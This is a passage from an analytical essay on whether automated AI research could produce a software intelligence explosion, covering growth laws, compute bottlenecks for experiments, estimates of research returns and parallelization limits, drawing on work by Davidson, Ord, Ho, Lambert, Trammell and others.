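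For software progress to keep accelerating, the ceiling and the supply of AI labour must each have a return above 1, meaning that each doubles more than once when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI becomes cheaper to run without becoming more able, the additional copies can only work on tasks that AI already does. If it becomes more able without becoming cheaper, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The simpler models leave this out because they treat enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. Tadepalli's example is that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

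Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the supply of AI labour and 3.45 for the ceiling, but the 95% intervals for both extend well below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations.

In this version, a high compute requirement for AI research can prevent acceleration. The return for the ceiling depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as software improves. If the last research tasks take enormously more effective compute than the others, that share shrinks slowly and the return could fall below 1. The estimate of 3.45 is well above 1, but it comes from the recent growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Tadepalli assumes that this pattern will hold for the remaining tasks, where the evidence is thinnest. A high requirement for other work, such as practising medicine, would not prevent acceleration as long as AI could do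 the research.

Others who have modeled the loop are also unsure whether it can sustain itself. In a research note, METR (2026) discusses *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of its staff helped to write. METR lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments. It finds none of the evidence for these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is least sure how much a gain in AI's abilities speeds up algorithmic progress.

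### Growth laws and kinds of explosion

In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling times add up to about 19 months even with infinitely many doublings. Taken literally, the equation implies that software quality would become infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects this to happen in practice, but the equation may still describe growth well for a while before it breaks down. Ord (2026) examines which growth laws lead to a singularity and which lead to milder acceleration in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

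Ord writes the rate of improvement as a function of software quality, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinite quality is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. The table gives some of Ord's cases.

| Rate of improvement is proportional to | Growth of A over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
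| a constant | linear | No |
| √A | quadratic | No |
| A | exponential | No |
| A × log(A) | doubly exponential | No |
| A² | hyperbolic | Yes |
| e^A | slower than any hyperbola until just before the end | Yes |

In Chan and colleagues' equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Ord calls this exponent r, although it is a different number from λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β. Under such a power law, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. If the rate were instead proportional to A × log(A), growth would be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the workforce grew, for example by learning from the others' results.

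Ord's main objection to singularities is that AI research proceeds in steps. Someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of steps fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the steps become. Even the A² law then gives only doubly exponential growth.

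A singularity becomes possible if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to shrink indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes the model good at research, and better pretraining takes months. Forethought's retraining variant assumes that training can keep getting shorter as progress speeds up, so it leaves out the limit that Ord considers most likely.

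If the generation time reaches a minimum and each generation improves software by the same proportion, growth settles into a fast exponential. Ord therefore expects progress during an explosion to start at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, continue at a high but steady rate, and level off as software approaches its limits.

The distance to the requirement matters more once doubling times stop shrinking, because every further doubling then takes the same time. Suppose that in Chan and colleagues' example no doubling could take less than a month. The 100-fold gain would still take about 16 months, but the 10,000-fold gain would take between 22 and 23 months instead of 18. A requirement 100 times higher would then add six or seven months, compared with 30 if every doubling took 4.5 months. A one-month minimum would therefore weaken the decoupling in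 this example without removing it.

Ord also doubts that unlimited growth in efficiency would produce AI that can do everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI may stop improving at work that can't be checked this way, however much effective compute it has. Setting a compute requirement for full automation assumes that enough effective compute will produce AI that can do all cognitive work. If Ord is right about this, software feedback could raise effective compute past any plausible requirement and still leave AI short of full automation.

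It would be hard to tell from early measurements which kind of growth was under way. If the rate of AI progress rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach a singularity if it continued this way. Estimates of r over a short period have the same weakness, because the outcome depends on how returns change later. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

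Takeoff can be fast without a singularity, or even continued acceleration. Ord notes that if automated research made progress ten times as fast and then kept it at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

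## The view that experiments tie takeoff to the supply of compute

Automated researchers could think of new methods much faster than a company could test them. Researchers usually can't tell from an idea alone whether it will improve an AI system, so they train models to find out, which takes chips. If its supply of chips stays fixed, a company with millions of AI researchers might have a long queue of untested ideas and only modestly faster progress.

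Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are already short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. Its evidence includes a guess by one member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team that the work might go about five times as fast with ten times the compute. However, the extra compute would probably go to larger final training runs as well as experiments.

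Models of self-sustaining software progress often leave out the compute needed for experiments. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, "compute" means only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model therefore does not describe when a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an intelligence explosion.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

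Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour from people or AI systems. All three equal 1 at the start, so a Y of 10 means ten times the starting pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute matters relative to labour, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

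Suppose K stays fixed while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, just as 1/L does when ρ is −1. The labour term disappears, which leaves:

maximum Y = a^(1/ρ) × K

If a is 0.5 and K is 1, the maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ is −0.2; 0.5^(−2), or 4, when ρ is −0.5; and 2 when ρ is −1. The table shows how quickly progress approaches these maximums as research labour grows.

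| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |

A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in every column, so modest speed-ups early in automation would reveal little about where the ceiling is.

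The ceiling also depends on a, which Davidson treats as less important. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 from 32 to about 6. The guess about Gemini fits a value of roughly 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5.

The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling the number of chips would double it. If the number of chips does not grow, progress eventually slows because ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when the elasticity is below 1, lasting acceleration on fixed chips requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then also have set off an explosion.

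### The middle case

When ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

In this case, compute never caps progress, but it still weakens the effect of extra labour. If a is 0.5, each doubling of labour multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.41. Compute doesn't cap progress in Forethought's simulation of a software explosion either.

Under full automation, research labour grows in proportion to software quality A. If the Cobb-Douglas function replaces research labour in Chan and colleagues' growth equation, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ(1−a)−β). Progress then accelerates only if the effective return, which is r multiplied by labour's share (1−a), is above 1, where r is λ/β as before. This requires r to exceed 2 if a is 0.5, and 3.3 if a is 0.7. With a at 0.5, Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39 becomes an effective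 return of 0.70, so progress in their example would slow down instead of accelerating.

How much to reduce a published estimate of r depends on how the estimate accounts for compute, which grew alongside the number of researchers. The full reduction applies if r measures the effect of increasing labour and compute together.

### Experiments that grow with the frontier

A stronger version of the argument drops the assumption that a given amount of experiment compute is equally useful however large the company's main training run is. Some improvements show up only in large runs, so a company may have to test a method at a substantial fraction of the size at which it plans to use it. The experiments it needs therefore get larger as its models grow.

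Whitfill and Wu express the number of useful experiments as:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Training compute is the size of the company's largest run, and x is how many times smaller an experiment can be and still be informative enough. If runs one-hundredth the size of the largest are enough, x is 100. Suppose a company uses 10^27 operations a year for experiments and its largest run takes 10^26. It can carry out 1,000 useful experiments a year. If the largest run grows tenfold and research compute stays the same, the number falls to 100.

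Better software does not raise the number of useful experiments the company can run. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets it train a test model of a given ability with a tenth of the compute. But its largest model then has ten times the effective compute, and the effective compute of the test models has to grow in proportion. The company's total effective compute and the amount each experiment needs both grow tenfold, so it can still run only 1,000 useful experiments. If labour can't replace these experiments, a software explosion would reach its ceiling and stay there, even while software kept improving.

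On this view, the effect of a high compute requirement on takeoff after full automation would depend on how many times the company could repeat its largest run. A high requirement leaves extra chips for running AI researchers, and those chips could also run experiments, but each useful experiment would be proportionally larger. A company that met the requirement by putting nearly all its chips into one long run could therefore offer its new researchers few experiments, far fewer than if it had needed only a small share of its chips.

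The frontier version also fits recent history better in one respect. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff at leading companies recently grew two- to threefold. If labour and raw compute were hard to substitute, researchers should now be the scarcer input, and extra chips should add little. The guess about Gemini suggests the opposite. Counting frontier-size experiments instead of raw compute could resolve the puzzle, because the number of those experiments need not have grown as raw compute did. Whitfill and Wu tested both versions on company data and got opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute.

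### Davidson's replies

Researchers at Epoch AI had argued for a ceiling using Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure how they reached the tenfold figure, but calculated that a ρ of −0.4 would cap the pace of progress at about six times today's. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

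In the Forethought note, Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI research. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion could change it by many orders of magnitude. Most also measure effects over a short period, before firms have had time to reorganise. Over longer periods, labour and capital seem easier to substitute for each other. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

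The economic studies also count workers without adjusting for ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. If they are right, better staff alone would speed up research to the maximum implied by the manufacturing estimate.

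These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they do not provide a better one. An extrapolation this far beyond the data could be wrong in either direction, and eight guesses are weak evidence. Researchers would also have to test new ways of working, and some of those tests would need chips. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experiments. As he says, this wouldn't be feasible in practice. AI researchers themselves run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more compute than the experiments it replaced.

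Davidson bases his own range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, largely on his judgment about the maximum pace of software progress. He finds a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. This judgment draws partly on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping failed ones early and optimising every part of the software. Manufacturing offers fewer such opportunities. But the two sides disagree about this maximum, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low one.

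He also argues that values of ρ within his range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute would not hold back the early stages. But under the formula, the results differ well before that. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it is about 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. Compute might not stop an explosion early on, but it could slow the explosion several-fold.

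A more direct reply is that the bottleneck is the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, and that better software lets each experiment use less compute. In earlier work for Forethought, Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

The effect on the formula is large. If software becomes A times as efficient, the same chips can run A times as many AI researchers and A times as many experiments at a given level of ability. K becomes A × K and L becomes A × L, so A comes outside the brackets:

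Y = A × (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Research output then rises in proportion to A for any value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. But this holds only if experiments at a fixed level of ability stay as informative as before. If they have to keep up with the company's best models, the gain cancels out. So the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small runs as the gap between those runs and the best models grows.

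Davidson expects AI researchers to get better at extrapolating, so that they can learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this means a higher x. They point out that a fixed x, however high, does not change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. Those conditions change only if x keeps growing.

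For example, suppose that runs 1% the size of the largest are informative enough at first, and that software then becomes 10,000 times as efficient on the same chips. For the number of useful experiments to grow as much as software efficiency, runs one-millionth the size of the largest would have to be enough. The test models would have the same effective compute as those at the start, while the model they were meant to improve would have 10,000 times as much. AI researchers might be much better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, but nobody has shown that they could extrapolate this far. Progress could still be faster than it is today if the number of useful experiments grew more slowly than software efficiency.

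Davidson adds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over that decade, which is evidence against the claim that the number of near-frontier experiments alone determines how fast algorithms improve. More recent figures in Cunningham and colleagues also show training runs outgrowing chip supply, with training runs growing four- to fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

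It is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed chips. Leading companies may have increased their share of the world's chips, so their own capacity for such experiments may have fallen less than the world's. They also hired many more researchers. Each larger generation of training runs may also have let researchers find easy improvements, using new methods that were not worth using at smaller scales. Those easy improvements would run out if training runs stopped growing.

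**Research that needs little compute.** Davidson's last reply is that AI could improve by several routes, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute bottleneck. AI researchers might design better tools and instructions for an existing model, or have models generate data that improves their successors. If one route stalls for lack of chips, researchers can switch to another.

Work that needs few chips could start a fast takeoff without being enough to finish it, because the improvements available to it may be limited. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Suppose each accounts for half the compute in training. Even if AI reduces the compute for one to zero, the total only halves. Some improvements also have low limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code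 can at most double the speed of those calculations. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Davidson puts the chance of a large software explosion at 10–40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines it as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. If software has recently gained about half an order of magnitude a year, as Forethought's simulation assumes, progress would have to average at least ten times its recent pace for this to happen, so a ceiling of six times that pace would rule it out.

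### When the supply of chips grows too

The number of chips will not stay fixed for long. If experiments limit research and AI labour is abundant, research output grows as fast as experiment compute, and software settles into steady growth at r times the growth rate of that compute. With r at 1.39 and experiment compute growing 3.3-fold a year, software efficiency would grow about 5.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, software efficiency would grow about 1.4-fold. Takeoff speed would therefore depend heavily on how quickly companies could add chips. If useful experiments have to match the scale of frontier training runs, extra chips help only to the extent that companies expand their chip supply faster than their training runs.

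AI could increase the supply of compute by designing better chips and by earning money to pay for more chips and the factories that make them. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration, compared with about 65% for feedback through better chip technology and about 80% for feedback through chip production.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one economic model. Progress in one research field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if, together, these two feedbacks outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

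A simplified example, which is not from their paper, shows how two weak loops can add up. Take the Cobb-Douglas case with a at 0.5 and r at 1.39, so that the software loop has a strength of only 0.70. Suppose the company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, which it divides in constant proportions between experiments and AI researchers. Suppose also that 1% more effective compute raises revenue by θ%. If chip prices stay constant and chips do not wear out, progress accelerates when:

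r(1−a) + rθ/(1−θ) > 1

With θ at 0.2, the two terms are about 0.70 and 0.35, which add up to just over 1, so the two loops can sustain acceleration together but not alone. If there is a hard ceiling on what labour can achieve without more experiments, the first term falls to zero, and acceleration continues only if the second term exceeds 1 by itself, which requires θ to be above about 0.42. A shortage of experiments therefore does not rule out acceleration in the long run, but it ties the pace to how quickly the company can buy and install chips.

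*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that automating 13% of the tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth in its full model. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards this as automating a task in the production of final goods, because hardware research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Chan and colleagues' software-only example reaches the equivalent point sooner, after about 19 months.

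The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out bottlenecks. The model behind them treats tasks as Cobb-Douglas inputs, so slow progress on human tasks never caps output. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This answer does not carry over easily to experiments, because AI can take over their design and analysis but the training runs still need chips. Davidson and colleagues also warn that when feedback is only just strong enough, growth could take many decades to explode.

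Hardware feedback is slower than software feedback because companies have to make chips, build data centres and find power for them. Tadepalli holds physical compute fixed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* because it is unlikely to be part of the loop over the short periods in which people fear an explosion. The financial part of the loop has already begun. According to Cunningham and colleagues, revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending. But companies also need somewhere to run the chips they buy, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If research depends on experiments, delays in building data centres would slow takeoff even after AI had automated all the research labour.

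## How much progress more research effort buys

A higher compute requirement could delay full automation by a few months or by more than a decade, depending on r, the returns to research effort. In the example based on Chan and colleagues' equation, a requirement 100 times higher delayed it by less than three months when r was about 1.39 and by almost 15 years when r was about 0.8. Published estimates of r cover both values.

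### Estimating r from two growth rates

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues use this formula:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This follows from the growth equation behind the condition that r must exceed 1. In that equation, extra effort speeds progress up, and progress slows as ideas become harder to find. At a constant pace the two effects cancel, so the ratio of the growth rates equals λ/β, which is r. The rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.1. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6. If efficiency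 doubles while effort triples, r is about 0.6. The ratio underestimates r when progress is speeding up and overestimates it when progress is slowing down.

Research effort combines people, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. This assumes that a company moves money towards whichever input yields more progress per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each yields the same. At that point, if compute takes 60% of the budget, 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.6%. Real companies may not reach this balance. For example, if a company can't buy all the chips it wants, compute matters more to its research than compute's share of spending implies.

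In their own calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute each triple every year. Research effort therefore triples too, whatever the spending shares are, so r is exactly 1. They leave out inference compute because it was probably a small part of spending in 2024, when the efficiency estimate was made. It may not stay small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

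### Estimates from published papers

Davidson's 2023 estimate of 2.5 for image recognition was a single ratio with no error bars. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the first systematic attempt to estimate the returns to software research and show how uncertain the estimates are. Computer chess has a long series of program ratings, but most fields have only an average rate of software improvement, with no year-by-year record. For those fields, a statistician can start with a broad range of values for λ and β and give more weight to those that best fit the observed average, given the recorded growth in research. This produces a range for r.

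Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this method to three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so doubling cumulative effort would make software 2.3 to 3.7 times as efficient. The highest estimate is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

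Only the estimate for language models is clearly above 1, and it comes from a count of papers. Ho and Whitfill have even less confidence in the separate values of λ and β, and they call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio is more reliable, because the two growth rates constrain it but barely constrain either exponent alone.

### An estimate from OpenAI's spending

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort inside a company. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 1.3), and its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (0.85). For efficiency, they used a growth rate of roughly threefold a year (1.1).

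They took the weight on compute from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion would give compute 59% of the total. A broader count of research spending, which includes only research staff but adds the value of their shares in the company, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the midpoint of 67%, so research effort grew at:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

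Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. This is the return when people and compute grow together. In a software explosion only research labour grows, so in the Cobb-Douglas case the return that matters is r multiplied by labour's share:

0.96 × 0.33 ≈ 0.32

The same correction reduces the estimates from published papers to about 0.4 to 0.6. At those values, each doubling of software efficiency would take longer than the last, even with AI doing all the research.

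If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs without making the experiment less informative, the correction is unnecessary and the return, r, is the full 0.96. That is close enough to 1 that small changes in the inputs could move r to either side. For instance, a dollar buys more computing each year, so OpenAI's compute probably grew faster than its spending on compute, which would lower r. The rate of software progress is a much larger source of uncertainty.

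### How fast algorithms improve

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho collected estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability has fallen. A 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker found a similar rate in 2025, which Ho reports as 3 and Cunningham and colleagues report as 3.5. Other 2025 estimates range from 6 to 20, and Ho's best guess is 10.

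Some of these estimates come from picking a level of ability and plotting how much compute successive models needed to reach it. There are few models at each level and companies rarely publish their training compute, so the resulting trends can be implausible. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain every month, or about 240-million-fold a year. Other estimates fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho's own work of this kind assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

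The table shows how the choice of rate affects r. The first column of results uses Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples each year. The other two use Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, before and after multiplying by labour's share.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r with OpenAI's inputs | OpenAI figure × labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
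| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The rows from 2-fold to 50-fold span Ho's 80% interval, so uncertainty about the pace of progress alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it. Replacing the threefold rate with Ho's tenfold one doubles r. But if compute accounts for two-thirds of software progress and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall, even tenfold progress leaves r below 1. Software would have to improve about 33-fold a year for the last column to reach 1.

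The two growth rates also have to cover the same work. The tenfold rate includes gains from later stages of training, so research effort should include the people, chips and purchased data behind those gains. If companies recently sped up software progress by putting much more effort into these stages, dividing the new rate by the slower growth in effort from earlier years would overstate how much progress extra effort produces.

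### Biases in each direction

Some of the measured software progress came from larger training runs, because companies were using more compute every year. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM design was 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 operations and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10^16. The gain from a single discovery like this grows as companies scale up, so it looks like years of continuing progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain between the two designs to the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

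Separating gains by scale lowers r considerably. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimated pretraining progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at large scale. The team extrapolated these rates to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most 10^18. Researchers may also have found methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that work better in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

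**Later stages of training.** Most estimates of r are too low because they leave out improvements made after pretraining. The individual methods Epoch AI lists usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the compute.

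Some apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Ho doubts that the changes in design between the two models could explain such a gain. Companies now spend billions of dollars on training data, and neither staff numbers nor compute fully captures this spending. If it has grown faster than other inputs, research effort has grown faster than those measures suggest, and r is lower than it looks. Some efficiency gains also depend on a larger model whose compute isn't counted. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, but only because the larger model already existed.

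Counts of papers and authors are poor measures of research effort because ideas move between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a network, which came largely from computer vision and would be missed by a count of language papers. The estimate from OpenAI's spending leaves out universities and other companies, where researcher numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r, but only slightly if few outside ideas work at the scale of the largest models.

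Chan and colleagues note that counting a more capable AI researcher as some number of ordinary ones may underestimate r, because gains in ability could add more to research effort than this count implies. However, Ho and Whitfill note that if the goal is greater intelligence, the measure of output should also change. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train AI, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they can run it. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns on both.

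There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. After reviewing the evidence on scale, Ho considered a software explosion less likely than he had before, but still possible. In his essay for Epoch AI, he puts the chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year at roughly 15%. Davidson gives 10–40% for a similar event, so their forecasts overlap even though they disagree about compute bottlenecks.

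### Doubts about returns for AI researchers

All these estimates describe research led by people. Several sceptics argue that returns are already falling too fast for AI-driven progress to keep accelerating, or that a huge AI workforce would get less from each additional researcher than human teams have.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

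r can be above 1 even if research needs more and more resources. If r were 1.6, for example, researchers would still have to double their effort every year to triple efficiency every year. After full automation, though, tripling efficiency would supply more than the doubling in effort required. Naam's figure also describes the whole loop, whose strength depends on both r and how much each gain in AI's abilities adds to research effort. That contribution should grow as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam draws on, found a smaller shortfall in their own 2026 test and think the loop is getting stronger. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his economics blog, is agnostic because the case depends on so many assumptions.

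An experiment by METR provides more direct evidence of diminishing returns. METR asked an AI agent to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found its first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. It had apparently used up the easy improvements, while people could go on to harder ones. This is one run on one well-studied problem, and a more capable agent might get further. But it shows why early gains from AI research can't simply be extrapolated to a much larger research budget.

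In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, expects losses of this kind throughout the field. He thinks AI will become central to building its successors, but that adding agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste. He also expects agents to do best on narrow problems with a single score, such as reducing a model's errors in predicting text, but a better score there does not always give users a better model. The best human researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance.

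The estimates of r already reflect some of these losses, because human researchers also duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ, and face growing complexity, which raises β. Lambert's objection therefore holds only if AI researchers lose more to these problems than human researchers did. Narrow scores could cause larger losses, since r measures progress in efficiency and AI might improve efficiency without getting better at research. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Choosing among ideas is part of the broader judgment that Lambert thinks AI will lack.

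Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, but what this implies for r depends on the measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training compute. Linear progress on that index could therefore reflect exponential growth in efficiency, which means an r of 1 under full automation with a fixed supply of chips. If efficiency grew linearly, r would be about 0.5, assuming that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A compute requirement 100 times higher would add about two and a half years in the first case, at the recent pace of software progress, and much more in the second.

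### How many researchers can work at once

Companies are already finding out how much work they can divide among AI agents. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as using thousands of agents at once. The usual growth equation allows for duplicated work, but it still predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short.

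Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers this implausible (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar delays, because parts of an experiment can't start until earlier parts finish, and researchers need one another's results to decide what to try next.

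Trammell's model therefore limits useful research effort to the smaller of two quantities: the research inputs available, and the amount that current tools can divide, coordinate and put back together. A system for coordinating a team of AI agents is one such tool. A simplified version of the argument, with different equations from Trammell's, shows how this changes the role of r. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows in proportion to A^φ, where A is software quality. Once this limit applies, the growth rate becomes proportional to:

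A^(λφ−β)

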